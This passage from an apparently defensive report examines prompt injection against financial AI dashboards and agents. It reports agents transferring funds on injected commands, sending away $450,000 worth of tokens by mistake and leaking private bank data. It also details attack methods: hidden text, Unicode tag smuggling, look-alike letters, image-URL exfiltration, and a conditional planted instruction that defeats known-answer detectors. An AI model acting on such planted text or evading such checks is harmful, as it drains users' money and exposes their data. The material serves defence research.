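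The wallet came from Bankr, a service that lets people move cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. The reported sequence was:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token that expanded its ability to make transfers.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and got Grok to translate it.
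3. Grok's public reply contained the decoded text, which tagged Bankr's software agent, Bankrbot, and asked it to send the tokens to the attacker.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a valid command and sent them.

The evidence for these steps is weaker than the evidence for the transfer. The attacker's message is gone, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relies on other people's posts about it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also uses "reportedly" for most of the sequence. Sources also disagree about the membership token. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent it as a gift, while CryptoSlate reports that it was already in the wallet.

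If the sequence is right, Grok's only action was to publish a translation, a normal task for a chatbot. The money moved because Bankrbot accepted the attacker's words, which appeared under the wallet owner's name. A read-only dashboard assistant could end up in Grok's position if a firm connected the assistant's answers to another program, such as one that turns research notes into trade orders. Whether an assistant can move money therefore depends on every program that reads its output.

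Bankr previously had a safeguard against this. In March 2025, a user manipulated Grok into trying to hand over about 4 ETH in trading fees, and Bankless reported that Bankr then stopped responding to Grok. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said a later rewrite of the agent left out this block. After the May transfer, Bankr restored a stronger version and pointed users to optional controls, including a switch that disables commands from X replies.

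Bankr said 80% of the funds had come back. According to BeInCrypto, a group representing the token's community called the episode theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community obtained his personal details. The remaining 20% was still in dispute.

A trading agent that can only buy and sell could not have made this payment, so an attacker would have to profit indirectly, as in the backtests with false news.

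### Losses without an attacker

Agents also lose money and leak data through ordinary mistakes, and the results can look like an attack. Lobstar Wilde, an agent that ran on the open-source framework OpenClaw, often sent small amounts of cryptocurrency to people who begged for it online. When one stranger asked for about $320, the agent sent its entire holding of a token, roughly 52 million units, which its developer valued at $450,000.

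The developer first suspected prompt injection, but pashpashpash explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that the agent's session had crashed because a tool call's name was too long. A new session recovered the agent's habits from old messages, but not the fact that it already owned millions of tokens. The agent bought about $300 worth, saw 52 million in the wallet and assumed it had just bought them all.

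To tell the two apart, an investigator can check whether outside text specified the harmful part of the action. In the Grok case, the attacker's message reportedly asked for the transfer that followed. The stranger who wrote to Lobstar Wilde asked for less than a thousandth of the amount the agent sent. This check works only if someone has kept the text that the model read.

Agents can also leak data by mistake. In October, Ancell (2026) reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that an agent had posted a chief executive's bank balances and spending in the company's chat system after several agents shared one cloud computer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that, during training, uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting site because its collaborators could not open the local copy. It also notes that a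 check on a payment's recipient and amount works regardless of why the agent attempted the payment.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If a system has all three, an attacker can plant text that makes the model collect private data and transmit it. Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, since a persistent attacker will find whatever a filter misses.

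| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunq's assistant | Account transactions | A payment description | None shown without the customer, who would have to respond to the phishing message |
| Claude for Excel | A financial model | An imported dataset | An image formula, after an approval that hid it |
| Ramp's spreadsheet assistant | A financial model | An imported dataset | An image formula, with no approval |
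| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Workbooks across the user's account | An imported sheet | An outside script |
| Grok and Bankr | None needed | A post on X | A public reply, which triggered a payment |

The trifecta describes data theft, but not every attack on a dashboard. Misleading advice requires only untrusted content. The Grok transfer required untrusted content and the authority to pay, but no secret information, because anyone could look up the wallet. An operator who removes every way to send data out therefore protects the fund's private positions, but untrusted content can still steer the assistant's advice.

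The analyst's dashboard already has two of the three parts if it shows the fund's holdings next to news and social posts. It may also have the third, without anyone noticing, if the answer panel loads images from the web. A planted instruction can make the model write an image address that contains private figures, and the browser sends those figures to the attacker's server when it tries to display the image. Willison describes this as a common form of data theft from chatbots, and it works even on an assistant that has no permission to edit anything.

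Web search can also leak data. In September 2025, the researcher Abi Raghuram showed that hidden text in a PDF could make the assistant in Notion, a note-taking product, put a client list into a search query aimed at the attacker's site. Turning on web search in a dashboard may create the same risk if the search tool contacts addresses that the model writes.

Limiting the assistant to approved sites helps only if someone keeps the list up to date. Salesforce restricted the sites from which its AI agent's answers could load images, but the list still included an expired domain. Security researchers registered the domain, and customer data from the agent's answers arrived in their server logs.

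## What input sanitisation removes

Sanitisation is cleaning data with fixed rules before the model reads it. The rules don't judge whether a claim is true. They look at its form, such as whether a browser would display the text or whether a letter belongs to the wrong alphabet. A full pipeline has seven steps:

1. Drop the fields that the question does not need.
2. Keep only text that a person would see.
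3. Remove invisible characters.
4. Find letters that imitate other letters.
5. Check numbers and dates against a description of what each column may contain.
6. Limit the length.
7. Disable links and formulas.

The filter has to run after the software has decoded the page. A web page can write a character as a numeric code, for example, and an attacker can use this to get a suspicious character past a filter that runs before decoding.

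### Unneeded fields and hidden text

First, the operator lists the fields that each kind of question needs. If the analyst asks about the shipping company's share price, the model gets dates and closing prices but not the vendor's notes. This stops every attack in a discarded field, however well the attacker wrote it. On web pages, it also removes very little useful data. Khodayari and colleagues found 7,887 of their 15,387 injections in server headers, nearly all in invented fields such as "X-AI" that no analyst would need.

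Dropping fields can't help when the model needs the field containing the attack to answer the user's question. It can also remove a warning, such as a vendor's note that the latest month is provisional. Without that note, the model will treat the month as final.

The second step removes text that a page contains but does not show. Comments in the page's code are the easiest to remove, and on some sites they contain nearly all the hidden text addressed to AI systems. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined the introductory pages of the two million most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of the 107 such texts it found, 105 were in comments.

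Attackers also hide text with styling. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,397 injections in a colour too close to the background and 1,358 in tiny type, with some using several methods at once. Only 281 used the best-known method, a setting that tells the browser not to display a passage, or a similar one. An extractor that checks only whether the browser displays a passage would miss most of the injections hidden with styling.

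To find hidden text, Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in a real browser, waited 30 seconds for its scripts to finish and measured the text's size, colour and position. That delay is too long for a live news feed. Their colour test can also flag legitimate text, because it treats text as hidden if its contrast ratio is below 4.5, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines. Many ordinary pages have pale grey footnotes below that minimum, and a footnote may say that a profit figure excludes a lawsuit. Strict extraction can also delete genuine text behind a "read more" button or in a closed tab.

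### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes some characters with no visible shape. One group, the tag characters, contains an invisible copy of the Latin alphabet, so an attacker can hide a whole instruction inside a normal headline.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow an instruction, written in invisible characters, to give a different answer to a trivia question. Without tools or hints, no model followed the instruction more than 1.1% of the time. Being able to run code raised this to as much as 11%. When the prompt also explained how to decode the characters, the most susceptible models followed the instruction nearly every time. Someone who posts on social media can't add that explanation to the prompt, but a malicious widget provider might put it in a description. The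 threat to a read-only assistant that can't run code is therefore small, although the models tested are no longer the newest.

Input sanitisation needs to remove more than the few best-known invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Of these, 130 left no visible trace in any of the three.

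A filter can also create the characters it is supposed to remove. Java stores each tag character as two halves. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that an attacker can place one tag character between the two halves of another. When the filter deletes the inner character, the outer halves join to form a new tag character. The filter therefore has to run repeatedly until the text stops changing.

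Deleting too many invisible characters damages legitimate text. According to AWS, some flag emojis, such as those of England, Scotland and Wales, turn into plain black flags without their tag characters. Some languages also need invisible characters for correct spelling. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a Persian example in which one invisible character distinguishes "a letter" from "names". The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka also looks wrong without one. A careful filter allows these characters only in the scripts and emojis that need them.

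### Look-alike letters

Suppose a shipping company is called Ocean Lines, and an attacker replaces the "c" in "Ocean" with the Cyrillic letter "с". The two letters look the same on the screen, but the computer stores a different number for each.

| Letter | Genuine name | Altered name | Altered name after NFKC | Altered name after the confusables table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | U+004F | U+004F | U+004F | U+004F |
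| c | U+0063 | **U+0441** | **U+0441** | U+0063 |
| e | U+0065 | U+0065 | U+0065 | U+0065 |
| a | U+0061 | U+0061 | U+0061 | U+0061 |
| n | U+006E | U+006E | U+006E | U+006E |

Programmers often clean text with Unicode normalisation, which converts different versions of the same character to a single one. NFKC, the most thorough form, uses a list of equivalents to replace characters such as the wide "ｃ" of East Asian typesetting with an ordinary "c". The Cyrillic "с" looks like a Latin "c" but has no equivalent in the list because it is a different letter. NFKC therefore leaves a name unchanged if someone has swapped its Latin "c" for the Cyrillic letter.

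NFKC can also corrupt financial data. It turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so revenue of 45 with a footnote mark (45²) becomes 452. A bond price of 99¼ becomes 991/4. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

The consortium publishes a separate table of confusable characters, and one of its lines maps U+0441 to U+0063. Software uses the table to reduce a name to a "skeleton". For an ordinary left-to-right name, it separates letters from their accents, removes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its listed look-alike and separates any accents again. Two names are confusable if their skeletons match:

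skeleton(altered "Oсean") = skeleton(genuine "Ocean")

The dashboard can use Unicode's confusables table to convert each name in an article into a "skeleton", which replaces lookalike characters with a standard one. It can then compare the result with the skeletons of the companies it tracks. If the skeletons match but the original characters differ, the dashboard can flag the article or restore the genuine name. It should not send the skeleton to the model, because the table also turns the digit 1 into the letter l, which would corrupt the figures.

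A simpler rule flags any word that mixes alphabets. It would catch the altered "Oсean" but miss a name made up entirely of look-alikes, such as Exxon Mobil's ticker, XOM, written with three Cyrillic letters. The consortium warns that flagging every word that has a look-alike in another alphabet would catch many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. Comparing names with a list of known companies avoids most of these false alarms, but it protects only the names on the list.

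### Numbers, dates and length

A schema describes what each column may contain. It might require cargo volume to be a positive number of tonnes, a date to be real and not in the future, and an analyst rating to be "buy", "hold" or "sell". No instruction can fit in a column that accepts only numbers. A limit on daily price changes would also have stopped the false 61% fall in Microsoft's shares that misled a trading agent in an earlier experiment.

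True values can also break sensible rules. In April 2020 the main US oil futures contract closed at about −$37 a barrel, which a rule requiring positive prices would have rejected. In June 2024 Nvidia's share price fell by about 90% overnight because the company had split each share into ten. Unusual values therefore need to be checked against another source rather than automatically deleted. A schema also does little for a notes column, where almost any sentence is valid.

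Limiting length keeps one source from filling the context and leaves less room for elaborate attacks. The limit should apply after invisible characters are removed, or an attacker could use them to push genuine text past the cut-off. But short attacks also work. The attack on bunq fitted in a payment description, and the false reports that misled a trading agent on all 15 stocks were about 30 words each. A limit tight enough to block those would leave little more than headlines. Even a generous limit may cut the last paragraph of an article, which might contain the company's denial.

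### Links and formulas

The last step makes links and formulas harmless. The software can replace each web address with a label such as "link 3" and keep the real address outside the model's context. The analyst can still open the source, but the model can't copy a phishing address into its answer. The model loses a clue to the source's quality unless the label includes the site's name.

Spreadsheet programs may treat a cell as a formula if it begins with an equals sign, a plus, a minus or an @ sign. A common defence is to put an apostrophe in front so that the program treats the cell as text. If applied carelessly, this defence also turns a loss of −4.2 million into text, which a total may then leave out.

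Sanitising the input doesn't control what the model writes. In two of the spreadsheet attacks, the assistant itself inserted the formula that sent data out. The same checks therefore have to run on the answer before the dashboard displays it.

### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured what hidden text and look-alike letters can cost when nobody removes them. They built a trading system for ten large US stocks. One part forecasts each stock's next price from the previous 50 trading days. The other matches headlines to companies and scores their sentiment from −1 to 1, using FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. The system averages the sentiment over seven days and combines the two parts:

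signal = w₁ × forecast price change + w₂ × average sentiment

The weights w₁ and w₂ sum to 1. The system buys when the signal is above a threshold, bets on a fall when it is equally far below zero, and otherwise holds cash. Rizvani and colleagues simulated 14 months of trading, from February 2024 to April 2025, with $1 million and realistic trading costs. The system gained 19.22%, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

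The attacker could alter headlines about one stock on one day but had no access to the trading system. One attack put Cyrillic letters in the company's name. The other added a phrase about losses and layoffs that is invisible in a browser. Rizvani and colleagues tried each attack on every stock for every day it had news, which took about 8,000 simulations.

| Result with FinBERT | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
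|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99% not matched to the company | 67% with sentiment reversed |
| Average change in the 14-month return | −3.67 percentage points | −3.18 percentage points |
| Worst case | −17.7 percentage points | −17.7 percentage points |

(The paper's introduction gives 67% for hidden text, while its detailed results give 65.6%.)

The two error rates measure different things. The system already failed to match about 10% of headlines without an attack, so look-alikes caused roughly 89 percentage points of the 99%. The hidden-text figure leaves out headlines that were already negative, since their sentiment could not reverse. In one example with nine Nvidia headlines, seven reversed and the other two, which were already negative, became more so.

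Both worst cases came from altering Tesla headlines on February 28, 2024. The system would still have ended with a gain of about 1.5%, so its owner might never have suspected an attack. Altering Nvidia's name a day later raised the return by 4.58 points. The abstract and the survey by Ren and colleagues call these returns annual, but the figures cover all 14 months.

An average loss of over three points is surprisingly large for one day's news about one stock. Rizvani and colleagues explain that one wrong decision changes how much money is available for later trades. But the look-alike attack mainly makes the system overlook some headlines. A brief fault at the news vendor might have cost about as much, though the study did not test this. The losses therefore partly reflect how sensitive this system was to small changes.

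The matching failure could also affect a dashboard. If the analyst searches for news about Ocean Lines, an article that spells the company's name with a Cyrillic letter may not appear. A company could hide bad news from analysts this way, a possibility Rizvani and colleagues credit to earlier researchers.

### How other models coped

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the attacks with nine other models. The table shows seven of them and FinBERT.

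| Model | Company recognised, no attack | Company recognised, look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

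The Cyrillic letters often did not fool the reasoning model o3, but hidden text still reversed its reading of 40% of headlines. Its confidence also rose under that attack, so an operator could not catch the errors by watching for low confidence. The finance models were among the easiest to mislead. All these versions date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

The paper also reports that look-alike letters changed the final return by an average of 0.5 points with o3 and 4.0 with FinGPT. These figures deserve some caution because, for all nine additional models, the share of days on which the attack affected trading equals the drop in company recognition to one decimal place. Separate simulations would be unlikely to produce that match.

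### Whether real products clean their data

Rizvani and colleagues checked the mid-2025 versions of four software libraries for collecting web pages. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text by default. Newspaper3k removed some of it. None of the four normalised Unicode characters.

Rizvani and colleagues also judged the trading platforms Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB vulnerable. The OpenBB finding concerns the news scraper in version 4.4.5 of its data software. It does not show what the Copilot receives from a widget, and a firm can add its own cleaning at several points in between. They notified the platforms in September 2025 but do not report any response.

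They also surveyed people who work in financial technology that month. Of 83 people invited, 27 replied, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds. Nineteen said that using AI for news-driven trading or sentiment analysis was at least somewhat common in their industry, and 24 considered it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade. The sample is small, and the question covered manipulated news of any kind, so the survey does not show that practitioners expect hidden text or look-alike letters. Sixteen respondents relied on data providers to prepare their news, and a dashboard operator who does the same would need to ask the provider what it removes.

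Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that changes Cyrillic look-alikes back into Latin letters. It stopped their attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. This was an easy test, because the filter reverses the same list of substitutions that the attack used. An attacker could write "Goog|e" with a vertical bar instead. Replacing every bar with an "l" would damage genuine headlines that use the bar as a separator, and Rizvani and colleagues found such a headline in their data.

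They also recommend that models flag suspicious text and that vendors disclose their sanitisation rules. Vendors should record each headline's source and retrieval time, and keep both the original code and an image of the page as readers see it. An investigator could then compare the two and find text that only the model received. These records would not prevent the first bad answer, but they could show which supplier let the text through.

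### What passes every step

Suppose the analyst asks for the latest news about Ocean Lines, and the social media panel returns an attacker's post claiming that a port authority has detained three of its ships. Answering the question requires the text of the post, so the first step keeps it. The later steps also leave it unchanged, because the text is visible, uses ordinary Latin letters with no invisible characters, has a valid date, and is one sentence long with no link or formula. The model therefore receives the post exactly as the attacker wrote it.

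A false number can pass just as easily. Suppose Ocean Lines carried 100,000 tonnes of cargo last month and someone changes the vendor's figure to 94,000. The schema requires a positive number and might flag a monthly change of more than 20%, so it accepts 94,000. Lowering the limit to 5% would catch this change, but it would also flag many real ones, including the declines an analyst most wants to know about.

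The planted note that asks for cancelled contracts to be left out also gets through sanitisation, unless the operator drops the notes column. An extra rule that deletes sentences with typical attack phrases would miss this note, which contains none, and would also remove harmless text. When Google searched the web for prompt injections, many of its early matches were research papers, security articles and educational posts about the subject.

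## What injection detectors catch and miss

Cleaning rules let through the planted note in the vendor's dataset because its form is ordinary. A detector instead tries to identify whether the text is an attack. It scores each item and flags any that score above a threshold. The dashboard can then drop the flagged item, hide it from the model or ask a person to look at it.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items. Recall is the share of attacks the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags. Researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A detector can have a good AUROC and still catch few attacks at the low FPR required for a busy news feed, so *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*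 (2026) also evaluates detectors as allow-or-block decisions under a limit on false positives.

### How the detectors work

**Pattern rules** compare the text with a list of typical attack phrases and almost instantly return a match or no match. They miss any wording that isn't on the list.

**Trained text classifiers** are small language models that return a score. Developers train them on harmless texts and known attacks. Two widely tested ones, Meta's Prompt Guard and a detector from Protect AI, are free to download. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured an average delay of about 45 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2 in *From Detection to Decision*, but delays depend heavily on the setup. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 14 milliseconds for its model in one configuration and 33 in another. Some products pass difficult items to a slower second stage. One of them, described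 by its vendor in *Gate AI* (2026), has a median delay of 53 milliseconds, but one item in twenty takes more than 571 milliseconds.

**A second language model** can act as a judge. Lan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for the probability of an attack, a yes-or-no decision and a short reason. Each check took 3.9 seconds on average. If a query returned 50 social posts and the judge read them one at a time, the analyst would wait more than three minutes. The judge also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to influence its verdict.

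**Known-answer tests** use a model's weakness to injection as an alarm. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, describe the procedure:

1. The software chooses a random string as a secret key.
2. It tells a separate model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the item it wants to check.
3. If the model returns the key, the item passes.
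4. If the key is missing, the software assumes the model followed an instruction in the item, and flags it.

This costs an extra model call per item. A false report would normally pass, because it gives the model no competing task.

**Probes** read the assistant's own model instead of the text. As the model processes its context, each layer produces a list of numbers, h. A linear probe gives each number a learned weight and adds them up:

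score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains the weights, b is a constant and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds very little delay. But a firm that uses a model through an API usually can't see h, so it has to rely on the provider to run the probe. Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026).

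### Performance against fixed attacks

Lan and colleagues compared four detectors on 47,611 texts that none of them had been tuned on. Jev is a commercial model designed to return reliable probabilities for automated decisions.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at default threshold | FPR at default threshold | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0.714 | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.3% | 46 ms |
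| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.757 | 1.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% | 44 ms |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.8% | 191 ms |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.897 | 8.4% | 82.9% | 13.0% | 3,890 ms |

At a 1% false positive rate, the best detector missed seven in eight attacks. The test was hard and unbalanced, since 88% of the texts were attacks, mostly from a single benchmark.

The larger Prompt Guard gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 1%, so sending just the uncertain items to a second check would leave most of them undetected. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, Lan and colleagues had to send about 92% of all texts to the GPT-5.5 judge, which they had set to block almost anything doubtful. The combined system then blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless texts.

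Another test produced quite different results. On documents retrieved to answer a user's question, *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports 88.8% recall at 7% FPR for Protect AI's detector, well ahead of pattern rules. An earlier version of Prompt Guard caught 90% of attacks but flagged 69% of harmless documents, mostly because ordinary how-to text contains commands. The paper's own detector also takes the user's question as input. Its recall was 10.6 percentage points higher than Protect AI's, and its FPR was less than half as high. Because it needs the question, however, it can't screen items as they arrive in the feed.

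Prompt Guard missed most attacks in one test and flagged most harmless text in the other. The tests used different versions of it and different data, so an operator can't assume that a published error rate will hold on its own feeds.

Words that are common in injections make false alarms more likely. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts containing such words. The false-alarm rate of one detector, Granite, rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three. A company's notice asking investors to disregard an earlier earnings release might set off the same alarm.

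There are almost no measurements of injection detectors on financial text. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that a Granite model flagged 54.9% of 532 harmless texts that the paper describes as financial, while the paper's own detector flagged 47.4%. But these texts come from BeaverTails, a general collection of questions and answers about harmful topics, and the test was for harmful content, not injection. It therefore provides little evidence of how an injection detector would handle filings or market news.

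### What probes learn

Probes, which read a model's internal activity, can score well on the usual test without recognising injections, because the injections in that test arrive at predictable moments and make the tool's output longer. Kale and Vishwanath tested simulated agents for banking, office work, Slack and travel booking, and found that a simple formula using only the position in the conversation and the length of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

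Kale and Vishwanath tested probes at the same point in the same task, but with the injection removed. Probes trained in the usual way still flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases across six open models. After such cases were added to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks, the false-alarm rate fell to 17%, and the rate for the formatted notices fell from 98% to 11%. The new probes still flagged 33% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

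The new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, using a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications. In applications they weren't trained on, they caught 82%, with large differences between models. A bank or dashboard operator that adopts a probe trained on someone else's product should expect a rate closer to 82%.

A probe can also be better at detecting attacks that fail than attacks that succeed. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five ways of reading internal activity on two open models, with overall AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.94. A probe called PIShield had the highest overall score, on the model Gemma, but it scored 0.980 on attacks that Gemma resisted and only 0.821 on those that worked. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention has shifted from the user's request,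 did better on successful attacks with both models. An operator choosing a detector should therefore ask for its recall on attacks that changed the assistant's behaviour.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a dashboard takes in 10,000 items a day and five are malicious. A detector with 95% recall and 1% FPR would catch 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 attacks on an average day. It would also flag 9,995 × 0.01, or about 100, of the harmless items. The share of alerts that are real is

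4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 99.95) ≈ 4.5%

or about one alert in 22. The table repeats the calculation with measured rates from the two studies above. It assumes that those rates would hold on the dashboard's data.

| Detector | Recall | FPR | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 95% | 1% | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| Protect AI | 88.8% | 7% | 4.44 | 700 | 0.6% |
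| Jev | 12.5% | 1% | 0.63 | 100 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 8.4% | 1% | 0.42 | 100 | 0.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 1.2% | 1% | 0.06 | 100 | 0.06% |
| Needed for about half of alerts to be real | 95% | 0.05% | 4.75 | 5 | 49% |

The larger Prompt Guard would catch one attack about every 17 days and raise 1,700 false alarms in that time. A reviewer would probably stop checking the alarms long before the real attack arrived.

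A second check helps if its mistakes differ from the first detector's. Suppose the GPT-5.5 judge, at its default threshold, reviews only the 105 or so items that the example detector flags. It would still flag about 3.9 of the 4.75 attacks and 13 of the 100 false alarms, so nearly a quarter of the remaining alerts would be real. The review would take about seven minutes a day. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, but an item that confuses one may well confuse the other.

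If the dashboard deletes flagged items automatically, nobody has to review them, but the analyst loses about 100 genuine items a day without knowing it. Missing a profit warning could cost more than many of the attacks.

### What happens when attackers adapt

All the rates so far come from attacks that were not tailored to the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could revise their text. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

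The detector tests used a search program in which a language model repeatedly revised an attack based on the target's response. The model also had access to the detector's score and whether the detector had raised a flag. The program had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, covering Slack, travel and office work. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. MELON, in the last row, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the same tool calls appear again, MELON attributes them to the data.

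| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Median attempts before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

(The medians leave out scenarios in which the attack never succeeded.)

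PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack in this test but failed in most scenarios once the attacker could adapt. PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. PIGuard still helped somewhat against the adaptive attack when GPT-5 Mini was the agent, reducing the attack's success rate from 75% without a defence to 49%.

The winning texts often looked harmless. One that got past Protect AI's detector was written as a note about company policy, under which rescheduling a meeting also meant deleting a tracking file. The payment description that bunq's guardrails missed worked similarly. A detection threshold low enough to flag such notes would also flag real office instructions.

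Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in all of them, while the program succeeded in 69%. Many individual attempts still failed. Against one Gemini model, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would matter against an attacker with only one or two chances.

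### The flaw in known-answer tests

Known-answer tests have a more basic weakness. *DataSentinel* (2025) trained its detection model to be unusually easy to distract, so that even a subtle injection would make it forget the key. The paper anticipated adaptive attacks and reported that the method could still detect them.

Some detectors tell a model to repeat a key while it reads an item, and flag the item if the model doesn't return the key. Choudhary and colleagues bypassed this check without any automated search. Because the model sees the instruction and the item in the same context, text planted in the item can refer to the instruction. Their planted text tells the model to return the key if it has been asked for one, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detection model returns the key, so the item passes. The assistant then reads the same text without the instruction to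 repeat the key, and follows the attack. Detection rates fell as low as 1.5%, while the attack succeeded up to 88% of the time. Training the detection model to follow planted instructions made the detector easier to bypass, because the model also followed the planted instruction to return the key.

Nasr and colleagues also broke DataSentinel by redefining the task. They used a conditional instruction against MELON, and the attack's success rate with a Llama model rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

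### Adaptive attacks in 2026

In April, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary software to check each answer for the secrets before the user saw it. On a dashboard, such a filter could look for account numbers, but it could not recognise a recommendation that an attacker had steered, because there is no fixed string to search for.

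Google DeepMind published a much stronger attack in November. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) used 16 AI agents that shared notes and copied each other's best ideas, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. Each attack tried to make a model take a harmless action unrelated to its task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. The attack succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Against three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, it succeeded in 99.

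Kurakin and colleagues turned off all external detectors for these tests, so the results show what a detector would have to catch if the model were the only other protection. A model might refuse harmful actions more often than the harmless ones tested here. But biased investment advice isn't obviously harmful either, so the tests may be a fair comparison for a dashboard.

They also ran a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with the product's usual defences switched on. A weaker version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with 2 for an existing public attack tool. That success rate is far below those Nasr and colleagues found, but the attacker had 25 attempts instead of 800, and the test does not separate the detectors' effect from the model's own resistance.

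An attacker who plants a post about a shipping company usually can't try 320 versions on the same analyst, but they can test versions beforehand, as Hou and colleagues did with SAVOR. Several of these detectors are free to download, so an attacker can rewrite a post until it passes.

### The case for keeping detectors

Nasr and colleagues object to treating detectors as sufficient, but they do not recommend abandoning them. Detectors are easy to install and stop some careless attackers.

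*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work in different ways, on the grounds that a higher score on a fixed benchmark rarely makes a detector harder to evade. An experiment in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) offers some support. Attackers with full access to a small model added a string of characters designed to fool a probe. The probe's recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 100% to 47.5%, while the recall of Protect AI's text classifier fell only from 62.5% to 60%. But the attackers were trying to fool only the probe. Nasr and colleagues report that their own attacks still got through when several guardrails worked together.

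*BASIS* (2026) combines two probes, one that detects injections and one that estimates whether the model is likely to follow them. Its developers attacked it with full access to the model. The attacks weakened it, especially when they targeted the second probe, but in most settings none got through. Each setting had only 50 attack samples, so even zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%. Other researchers may also find better attacks than the developers did.

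### Why one item is not enough to expose a false report

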